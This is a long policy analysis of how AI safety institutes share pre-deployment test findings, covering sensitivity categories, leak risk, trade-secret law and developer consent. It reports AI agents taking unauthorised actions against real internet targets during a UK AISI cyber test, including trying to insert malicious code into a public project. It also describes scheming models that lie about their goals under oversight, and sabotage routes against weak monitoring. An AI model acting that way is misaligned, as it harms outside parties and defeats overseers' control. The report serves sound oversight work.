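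Judging was also harder. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the verdicts of two judge models differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were more lenient in most languages. One judge model classed an outcome as an outright refusal even though its own output stated that the agent had started on the harmful task. The human reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

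In the cyber strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They then changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered:

- **Choice of benchmark.** This had the largest effect, since both models did much worse on Cybench.
- **Prompts and tools.** Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference.
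- **Token limit.** Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model hit the limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench but was getting nowhere with the tokens it had.
- **Number of attempts.** Results became steadier over the first five attempts at each task and hardly changed after that.
- **Faulty test computers.** The models ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low.

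They also varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their statistical analysis, Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected. Their list of key findings, which UK AISI repeats in its summary, reverses the two models. The analysis is probably right, because it gives a plausible reason for Model F's result, which is that other settings already limited how varied its output could be. Readers can spot the error because the full report is public. If one institute had passed only the key findings to another, the second would have had no reason to doubt them.

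### Who does the testing

In all three exercises, the members that led the work also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom did so every time. Adan and colleagues checked the published reports member by member and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues see this as participation without control, but acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work and don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a different role.

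In the second exercise, most members worked from outputs that Singapore sent them and did not run the models themselves. In principle, an institute with pre-deployment access to a model could also send outputs to the other members, so the developer would not have to open its systems to ten governments. The developer would still have to allow the institute to share the outputs.

### What members have agreed and what they leave open

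After the San Diego meeting of December 2025, the members turned these lessons into general principles. The AI Security Institute published eight areas of consensus the following February. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the test settings to the purpose, which may be the model's best performance or its everyday performance
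- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately in their reports
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are, and design tests that reflect real use
- consider different languages and cultures

NIST called this a "preliminary consensus" and noted that much of it reflected CAISI's own work. Few evaluators would object to any of it. But the second principle is hard to apply to an unreleased model because nobody without access can repeat the test.

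The members left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what to test first when money and time are short, and how flexible a standard report form should be. They also left open how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it, and what information evaluators should share.

The Network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for the Seoul meeting in July. It is more specific, and its main advice on comparing scores fits what happened in 2024. The document says that evaluators comparing models should always score the answers in the same way, but that whether they should also use identical prompts depends on their purpose. To find out what a model can do, they need a prompt that works well for that model, as in the American approach to SQuAD2.0.

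The guidance also lists what evaluators should record so that others can interpret a score, including the exact version of the model, the company hosting it, the prompts, the temperature, how much reasoning the model was allowed and whether its safeguards were on. The host matters because companies can serve the same model with different limits or in a compressed form that performs worse. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, or they will overstate what the model can do. They should also check automatic judges against human reviewers.

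The Network's common method does not yet cover tests of safeguards or agents, assessments that need expert judges, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, or the interpretation of results. The American and British institutes used their early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely for tests of safeguards and agents, so the method leaves out much of the work for which pre-deployment access matters most. The AI Security Institute says members plan to take up agents next.

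In *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents the guidance as help mainly for outside evaluators who assess models for businesses and governments, rather than for the institutes themselves. Anyone can read it, so membership in the Network gives a country no special access to it.

Individual members have also taken up some of the open questions. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform, then begin with a light version. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argued that tests should resemble how people will really use a product. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute and published by the Canadian innovation ministry, ISED, proposed different levels of detail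 for the public, for trusted bodies and for developers. It suggested that findings on how to jailbreak a model "could be securely transmitted" to developers or to government institutions such as the Network's members. That is the closest any of these documents comes to the sensitive material, but it is a suggestion about what evaluators could do and does not describe an existing channel.

### What the public record shows

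The published documents show members sharing:

- **Methods:** prompts, guides for human reviewers, scoring rules and statistical techniques.
- **Software:** chiefly Inspect, which UK AISI created, and Moonshot, which Singapore uses. Both are open source. The third exercise also used CAISI's published version of Cybench, although the United States took no part.
- **Tests:** mostly public benchmarks, along with Kenya's fraud tasks and France's internal cyber benchmark.
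- **Outputs and logs:** transcripts from models that were public, or probably so in the case of the one closed model.
- **Staff time and expertise:** above all translation and review by people who know the language.

No public record shows members using the Network to share:

- access to a model before its release
- a developer's confidential specifications, such as the design of its safeguards
- the results of a pre-deployment test before the model came out
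- details of a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed

Such sharing may still have happened. Governments that exchange secrets successfully leave little trace of it, and the members' technical workshops are closed to the public. If all ten members had tested an unreleased model together, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it. Governments like to announce cooperation, and the American and British institutes published their joint tests of such models within weeks. But if one institute's director privately warned another about a flaw in a forthcoming model, neither would have any reason to publish it.

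## Which information is too sensitive to share with every member?

The secrets produced by a pre-deployment test can range from a launch date, which is worthless to a rival once the product is out, to a working attack on hospital software. If an institute treated them all alike, it would share either too much or too little. Thurnherr has proposed a way for the British and American institutes to sort these secrets. Both institutes have unusually good access to developers and could lose it if a company stopped trusting them.

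### Two questions, three categories

Thurnherr asks two questions about information that would be useful to share: whether it might contain sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute can share the information with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, the institute keeps it from the Network for now, though it might still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

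| Category | Items | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, including its strategy and research plans; standards for evaluation; standards for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the Network |
| "Gray area" | Early research on safety and evaluation; risk estimates and forecasts of capabilities; detailed test methods; results of tests after release; results of pre-deployment tests, once the model is out | Decide case by case |
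| "High trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies; results of pre-deployment tests, while the model is still unreleased; pre-deployment access; proprietary information such as model weights, training data and algorithms | Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share bilaterally |

Thurnherr sees advantages in sharing. If institutes agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Other institutes can also take on part of the work. But neither question covers how large these benefits are. Under a strict reading, a yes to either question keeps an item from the Network, even if the other members badly need it.

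Pre-deployment test results are "high trust" before the launch, because they could leak to the developer's competitors or to a rival state. After the launch they move to the "gray area". Competitors can then learn much of what they would want to know from the product itself, but the developer may still object if an institute shares details without asking. Waiting makes sharing safer, but by then the other institutes can no longer use the results to prepare for the launch.

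What the Network has shared so far fits this scheme fairly well. The Inspect software, the Engineering Playbook and the Network's guidance on automated tests are all "no brainers". UK AISI had just released the Playbook when members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. France's internal cyber benchmark belongs in the "gray area" because it contained detailed tests, and France chose to share it. The institutes may have reached similar judgments on their own, without following Thurnherr's scheme.

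Thurnherr admits the categories are broad and may need to change. For example, a detailed report of a break-in at an AI company could show thieves where to look for model weights, but a less detailed version might be safe to circulate. If the institutes gained statutory power to demand information, they would have less reason to worry about upsetting developers.

### One cyber test, item by item

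Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased model three weeks before its launch. The developer has switched off the safeguards, and the task is to break into a copy of a small company's computer network. The model fails at first, then succeeds when the testers give it better instructions and an extra tool. The institute now has six things that it could share, and Thurnherr's questions would sort them roughly like this:

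| Item | Proprietary? | Harm from a leak? | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test code | No | Unclear | Case by case | Case by case |
| Method for drawing out the ability | No | Unclear | Case by case | Case by case |
| Score | Yes | Unclear | High trust | Case by case |
| Transcript | Yes | Yes | High trust | Depends on its contents |
| Access to the model | Yes | Yes | High trust | Finished version public, unprotected version still high trust |
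| Release date | Yes | No | High trust | Public |

**Test code.** The institute wrote the code, so sharing it exposes no company's secrets. Sharing code from a public benchmark would be a "no brainer". The main danger with private tasks, which neither question covers well, is that they could leak. Developers may then train models on them, by accident or on purpose, and later scores would mean little.

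**Method.** The instructions and the extra tool are testing know-how, but a criminal could use them for the same purpose. Thurnherr puts detailed methods in the "gray area" partly for this reason. If the method worked only because the developer had told the testers about a weak point in its safeguards, the answer to the first question would change to yes.

A rival can judge how strong an unreleased model is from a high score on a known test. An attacker can do little with the score, though it might give them a reason to try to get hold of the model. But the score alone may not help another institute much either. As the Llama exercise showed, interpreting a score can require the code and logs behind it, and an unreleased model's logs are more sensitive than its score.

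A **transcript** records every step, so it may contain a working attack as well as the model's reasoning. Releasing the model does not make the attack harmless. If the attack exploits a flaw in real software, how sensitive it is depends on when the software's maker fixes the flaw, which could be before or long after the release.

**Access.** After the launch anyone can use the finished model, but the version without safeguards is as dangerous as before.

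Leaking a release date would embarrass the developer and might help a competitor time its own launch, but it would not help anyone attack a computer network. The harm to the developer is enough to put the date in the same category as the model.

These secrets need different kinds of protection, which a single "high trust" category doesn't distinguish. The date loses its value over time, as does much of the score's value to a rival, so the institute can wait before sharing them. Waiting does much less to reduce the danger of sharing a working attack or an unprotected model, so the institute has to control who gets them.

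### Sorting by danger instead

An earlier proposal, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), written at the testing organisation Apollo Research, would sort information by how dangerous the model's abilities are. It starts from precursory capabilities, the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires, and would place them in zones that lead up to an agreed red line.

The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the mildest zone, a model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further along, it can work out that it is less likely to reach its goals if people discover them. Later still, it can lie about its abilities and goals, and close to the red line it can lie about its goals even under strong oversight.

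Developers would report a precursory capability to a safety institute as soon as their own tests detected it. The closer the capability was to the red line, the more strictly the institute would protect the report, if necessary by classifying it as a state secret. It would alert other institutes only if they could guarantee enough security.

Pistillo and Stix borrow two tools from intelligence work. American agencies mark some secret documents "REL TO", followed by the countries or organisations that may receive them, and a "REL TO AISI" label could mark those that cleared staff at safety institutes may receive. A "tearline" is a part of a secret report that others can act on without learning its sources or methods. For the imagined cyber test, it might read: "A model that may reach the public soon can break into a small company's network without human help." Officials in Tokyo or Nairobi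 could act on this warning even though it leaves out the developer's name, the score and the method. Recipients could probably still guess the developer, because so few companies build such models.

The two proposals differ most on alarming pre-release results. Thurnherr would withhold them from the Network, while Pistillo and Stix would protect them more heavily and share them with any institute that could keep them secure. Pistillo and Stix's approach is better for a danger that will soon cross borders. It works less well for commercial secrets, because a rival can learn how good the next product will be from even a result in the mildest zone. They reply that institutes do not compete with AI companies, but results could still leak.

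The zones also depend on abilities developing in a known order, which may not happen. OpenAI's o1, for example, stood out on some cryptography challenges but not on the British cyber tasks. Pistillo and Stix present their example of scheming only as an illustration, and the much harder job of agreeing on zones for each danger would remain.

They wanted institutes to start building the warning system in November 2024, but the Network has published nothing since then that describes one. They do point to a bilateral precedent. Under the agreement between the British and American governments, UK AISI gave its American counterpart the results of its tests on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes later tested the upgraded version together. This onward sharing of the original model's results took the bilateral route that Thurnherr would suggest for such results.

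### How fast does the risk grow?

Thurnherr warns that sharing information with more actors makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each institute holding a secret has the same chance, *p*, of leaking it, and that a leak at one institute has no connection with a leak at another. Each institute keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one leaks it is therefore:

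1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, which is an assumption for illustration and not an estimate, the results are:

| Institutes holding the secret | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |

A secret is more than four times as likely to leak when it is shared with the whole Network as when it is shared between two institutes. The risk also grows with the number of secrets shared. Two institutes that share five such secrets have an 18% chance of leaking at least one, the same as ten institutes that share a single secret.

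The developer could also leak the secret, so some risk exists before any institute gets involved. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by the blogger attacksurfaceai, describes two cases. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. If the reports are right, the second case supports the worry about adding more outsiders.

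The formula is too simple in several ways. First, it assumes that all members are equally secure. Suppose instead that nine institutes each have a 1% chance of leaking a secret and the tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak is again about 18%, but it falls below 9% if the tenth institute is left out. Which institutes receive a secret can therefore matter more than how many do. This supports Pistillo and Stix's condition that recipients must prove their security, but applying it could be awkward because the Network would have to tell some members that the others don't trust their security. Two governments that make their own agreement don't have to explain why they left anyone out.

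Leaks are not independent either, because institutes may share software or suppliers, so one fault can affect several of them. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had connected to the internet by mistake during cyber tests, and the same partner had built all four tests. These were failures to contain a model, not leaks of a secret, but they show how one supplier can cause problems in several places.

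A common cause of this kind makes the total risk lower than the formula gives. With ten institutes at a 2% risk each, the chance of a leak would be 2% if they always failed together, and 20%, the highest possible figure, if no two ever leaked the same secret. The 18% is therefore close to the worst case, as long as each institute's risk stays at 2%. That risk may rise, because a spy can choose the easiest of ten targets, and an official who leaks a document is harder to trace when ten institutes have a copy.

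The benefit of sharing grows too, but how much depends on the purpose. A developer needs only one good report to fix a flaw in a model, and a second institute mainly checks the first. But every country needs to be warned of an attack, because each has its own hospitals and banks to protect. When nine institutes already hold a secret, telling a tenth adds about 1.7 percentage points to the risk of a leak under the original assumptions. Telling the tenth is worthwhile if the benefit is greater than 1.7% of the damage a leak would do. Sharing a tearline might easily be worthwhile, since a leak would do little damage, but sharing a transcript containing a working attack might not be.

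### Every new test site must contain the model

Giving an institute access to a model creates a risk beyond leaks, because the model could take harmful actions during a test. Even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, the institute usually runs the model's commands on its own computers, often with some safeguards switched off. Every new test site therefore needs to prevent the model from doing harm outside the test.

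UK AISI's own site failed to do this in July 2026. The institute ran a cyber task 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

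UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. The developers' cyber filters were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all runs within an hour.

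The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a later post on the incident, UK AISI (2026) stressed that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

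UK AISI is one of the oldest and best-funded institutes, yet after the incident it needed about nine weeks and help from a national cyber agency before it could resume most of its work. An institute with a dozen staff would find it hard to do the same, and a developer could reasonably want to see such protections before letting it test a model without safeguards. The incident did not expose a developer's secrets, so it can't be used to estimate *p*, and it isn't evidence that other institutes would have done worse.

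Institutes can now at least work from published advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) covers tests in which a model has network access or reduced safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, give it limited permissions, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. If the Network's members adopted a common standard like this, developers would have less reason to assess each institute from scratch.

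Containing the model is only part of the job. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven security risks of outside testing:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login details
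- access that continues after the test

Their study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government regulators, but government testers would face most of the same problems. The danger also depends on the kind of access. According to Compare the Cloud's summary of the study, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, even simple queries can help an attacker learn about a system, while permission to change a model's internals could let someone corrupt its behaviour without setting off an alarm. Evaluators may also keep access they no longer need, according to the summary, because there is no standard procedure for withdrawing it. If ten institutes had access, a developer would have to close ten sets of accounts after every test.

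These are good reasons to limit how many places run an unreleased model, but much weaker reasons to withhold what one of those places finds. If UK AISI sent Japan's institute a two-page warning, the institute would need secure storage and trustworthy readers, but not a test site.

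## Why do developers object to their information being passed on?

A finding about an unreleased model usually contains information that the developer shared with the institute. If the institute passes the finding on, the developer loses control over who has that information and may have no agreement with the recipients. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to resist this. But they show some private evaluators more than they are known to show any government, so a general dislike of sharing secrets can't be the whole explanation.

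### What a developer could lose

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Training methods are probably the most valuable secret after the model itself, because a rival that learns which method worked can copy it without paying for the failed experiments.

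A safety finding can be hard to separate from such secrets. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the private evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because there is less time to test models when they improve quickly, but competitors would also like to know it. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the cuts targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

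Attackers could use a model's known weaknesses, and so could a competitor's sales staff. Test results may also move markets. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in a widely used program, that is bad news for the program's maker, and any official who hears it early could trade on it. The stakes for the developers themselves are also rising. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes them as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

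### How a trade secret can lose its protection

The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which covers all ten Network members, the information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive and British regulations from 2018 set much the same conditions.

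Sharing a secret with someone who has agreed to keep it is normally compatible with taking reasonable steps to protect it, but not if the recipient has no such duty. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had given to a government agency, the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right in it.

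A developer can therefore show its classifier design to UK AISI under a confidentiality agreement without much legal risk. Suppose UK AISI then sends the design to nine other institutes, relying only on the Network's mission statement, which imposes no duty of secrecy. If a rival later copied the design, the rival could argue that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, especially if the developer knew of the transfer and did not object. The argument might well fail, but the developer would have to fight it in court. And if one of the nine institutes published the design, the developer might win damages, but its competitors would still know how the classifier worked.

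### Government secrecy in ten legal systems

Governments have duties to protect company secrets, but most of them also have freedom-of-information laws, which let the public ask for official documents. A competitor or a journalist can use these laws too. The American, British and EU rules differ in several ways that matter to a developer:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
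| Duty to keep secrets | The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose them without legal authority | The general law of confidence, and any contract | Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets, including source code |
| Main ground for refusing a public request | Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act | Sections 41 and 43 of the Freedom of Information Act | The commercial-interests exception in the rules on access to EU documents |
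| Can the public interest override it? | Exemption 4 has no such test | Yes under section 43, and to a limited extent under section 41 | Yes |
| Passing secrets abroad | Needs consent or other legal authority | Depends largely on what the institute promised the developer | Article 78 allows it to foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. Companies used to have to show that release would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too.

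Section 41 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information from release if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. Section 43 covers trade secrets and harm to commercial interests, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in release. A developer could reasonably worry about how officials would apply that test to information about a dangerous flaw in a popular product.

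Exemption 4 and section 41 protect information that the government obtained from someone else, so they cover a developer's documents more clearly than an institute's own test results, which are the findings other institutes most need. A result may still qualify if it reveals what the developer supplied. Otherwise, UK AISI would have to rely on section 43 or the national security exemption, and both require it to consider the public interest. CAISI could classify a result if releasing it would damage national security, but not simply because it would embarrass a company.

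Article 78 requires the authorities that enforce the AI Act to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. It also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if a bilateral or multilateral arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality, so EU law does not limit sharing to bilateral arrangements. But UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, and the Network has not announced such an arrangement.

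The other members' rules differ too. Canada's access law forbids officials to release a company's trade secrets. Singapore has no general freedom-of-information law. Kenya's constitution gives citizens a right to information held by the state, which a 2016 law limits to protect commercial interests, among other things. Because a release in any one country makes the information public in all ten, the developer's lawyers would have to find out, for each country, who is bound to secrecy, who decides on a request, and whether the company gets a warning before release. In the United States, a 1987 executive order generally requires such a warning, whereas in Britain a code of practice encourages officials to consult the company.

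All three systems in the table let officials refuse most requests for a company's secrets, so these risks are easy to exaggerate. They give a developer good reason to object when an institute forwards a 50-page description of the developer's safeguards, but less reason to object to a short warning that leaves out how the model works.

### Consent, and why it produces pairs

Recipients usually address this objection by promising not to pass anything on without the source's consent. If the source agrees, the next recipient makes the same promise. Intelligence services have long worked this way and call it originator control. It lets a developer keep track of who holds its information, and it counts as a reasonable step to protect secrecy under trade-secret law. The 2024 agreement between the British and American governments allows such promises.

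Suppose UK AISI finds a flaw in an unreleased model and wants to tell the other nine members. It asks the developer, which considers them one at a time. The developer agrees to CAISI, which it already works with, and to Canada. It refuses a government with a competing AI company at home, and it delays its answer on another because its lawyers haven't studied that country's secrecy law. UK AISI ends up with two permissions, perhaps with different conditions, so it shares the finding with those two institutes bilaterally, even though all ten belong to the network.

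A developer could instead approve the whole group at once, but its answer would then depend on the member it trusted least. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 90% chance of accepting any given member and judges each independently. The chance that it accepts all nine is then 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the finding compares models from two companies, both must agree, and the chance falls to about 15%. In practice, a company that is comfortable with eight governments will probably be comfortable with the ninth, so approval of the whole group is more likely than these figures suggest. Still, requiring each developer to accept every member makes wide sharing much harder, even when no developer objects strongly to any one member.

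Requiring a company's consent before findings are shared also lets it suppress bad news. The company can refuse because a finding would reveal a training method or because it would be embarrassing, and the other institutes can't tell which. If the launch is two weeks away, the company can also keep the finding from them until after the launch by answering slowly.

### What an institute risks by sharing too freely

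According to Thurnherr, an institute probably wouldn't share information against the developer's wishes, even where no contract forbids it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property, and one that no longer trusts an institute may give it only the information the law requires. The two would also find it harder to work together on standards.

Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which each side behaves with future rounds in mind. Suppose each round of access is worth *v* to the institute, and sharing a finding without permission would bring it a one-off benefit *b*. The developer finds out with probability *d* and then ends the institute's access for good. The institute weights the next round at δ relative to this one, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is lower if the relationship may end for other reasons.

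All the future rounds together are worth *v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ and so on, which adds up to *v*δ/(1 − δ). By sharing, the institute risks losing this with probability *d*. It does better to keep the secret as long as:

*b* ≤ *d* × *v*δ/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.9 and *d* at 0.5, the right-hand side is 4.5*v*, so the institute would share only if the benefit of sharing were greater than that of four and a half rounds of access. These numbers are again assumptions, but they show why an institute may not share even a useful finding.

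An institute has less to lose by sharing information if it has the legal power to compel disclosure. If a law guaranteed 80% of the value of access, the institute would risk only the other 20%, and the threshold would fall to 0.9*v*. The threshold would stay above zero because officials can demand only what they know to ask for. Thurnherr notes that a loss of trust would hurt most where an institute lacks the authority to compel disclosure or doesn't know which information to request.

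The benefit *b* includes only what the sharing institute gains. A warning might help hospitals in Nairobi a great deal, but UK AISI would face the consequences of angering the developer. Unless the British government cares enough about Kenya's gain or expects something in return, its institute will share less than would be best for the ten countries together.

The argument is plausible but hard to test. No public case shows a developer cutting off an institute for sharing too much, but there would be few such cases if institutes keep quiet for fear of losing access, so their absence doesn't count against the argument. Some sharing has clearly been compatible with trust, since Anthropic let both institutes test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after UK AISI had passed on its results for the original. But UK AISI missed early access to models in 2026 with no public sign that it had been indiscreet.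 If an institute can lose access however careful it is, δ is lower and the institute has less to gain from discretion.

### Private evaluators see more than most governments

Some developers invite outsiders into their offices, so they probably do not object simply because they want as few outsiders as possible to see their secrets. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started doing this with six METR employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) compares their access to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

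This openness is fairly new. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but then seemed to have no special access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Rivals are therefore willing to trust the same outsider with secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered letting each other test their models, judging by the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

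The risk of a leak did not rule out deeper access either. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic announced the deeper access six weeks after the disclosure.

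Restricted releases, which give many outside organisations access to a new model, also show that developers can manage that many users. But they don't show that developers would trust those users with an unprotected version. Unlike in pre-deployment testing, the developer has already announced the model, so its existence and timing are no longer secret, and customers usually get the finished product without the developer's notes on its weak points.

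### Why these evaluators and not nine more governments?

The terms that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators suggest that developers object because they fear leaks. The fullest account comes from a Japanese editor, 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The evaluators work under an enforceable contract, use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and are walled off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It said it withholds architecture because evaluators also work for other companies, and a leak would be damaging while the information is rarely relevant to risk.

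Anthropic also keeps some control over what METR can publish. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require cuts in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR may tell readers how much access it had. For the assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, Anthropic could cut anything that was not public. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less information and have weaker rights to publish.

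Reuters' sources reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators embedded at their labs might take secrets to competitors. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic still reviews and approves reports from firms that are new to the work. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, though it usually removes secret details.

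A foreign institute differs from such an evaluator in several ways:

- **The developer chose the evaluator.** It can set the terms and decline to renew the contract. It has no say in who joins the Network.
- **A contract is easier to enforce.** A company can sue a nonprofit or an accounting and consulting firm. Suing a foreign state is slower and may be impossible, and many agreements with institutes are not legally binding in the first place.
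- **The evaluator can be sealed off.** Six named people can work on company laptops. An official may have to brief a minister, a security agency or a successor.
- **Freedom-of-information laws rarely reach private evaluators.** They generally do reach documents in a government's hands.
- **A government can act on what it learns.** It may regulate the developer, or favour a competitor based in its own country.

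Better contracts cannot remove the last difference, and some developers may care about it more than about leaks. The other four depend partly on how access is arranged. For example, a foreign institute could send two people to work in the developer's office under the same restrictions. Nobody has announced such a visit from most Network members, which suggests that technical secrecy is not the only obstacle.

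The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why institutes share so few conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish this unwelcome judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). If such a conclusion can be made public, it should be possible to share one confidentially with nine governments. However, METR's review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed, while a warning about an unreleased model has to arrive before the launch.

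Sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them also has limits. In another review, published on 20 October, METR examined what Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, including real examples of worrying behaviour and how the company's monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, this material made METR think that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. A foreign institute with only the public version would have been too optimistic about both.

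### Would sharing spare developers duplicate tests?

Developers have one commercial reason to want more sharing, which is that a deep review takes a lot of their time. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the company supplied an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 further questions in two months, as 春夏冬 reports. If ten institutes each asked as many, Anthropic would have to answer over 700. Satisfying one institute and letting it inform the others would be much less work.

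Some duplication is worthwhile. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same results, and the Network's first joint exercise showed how a second team can expose a faulty score. Results are also hard to reuse without common methods. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

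More importantly, most developers do not face ten demands. If *k* institutes can insist on their own test and each test costs the developer *c*, then sharing one institute's results saves at most (*k* − 1) × *c*. Where access is voluntary, *k* is close to zero because the developer can turn down any institute. Refusing lets it avoid the extra tests without risking the spread of its information.

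## How can the developer's home government limit foreign testing?

A developer that is willing to show a model to a foreign institute may still need its own government's agreement. That government is usually the US, because most of the companies whose unreleased models matter to the Network are American. In 2026 the US government used export law, a voluntary review scheme and private requests to influence who could use new models and when. UK AISI reportedly lost its early access for several weeks because of one of those requests.

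### The case for patching at home first

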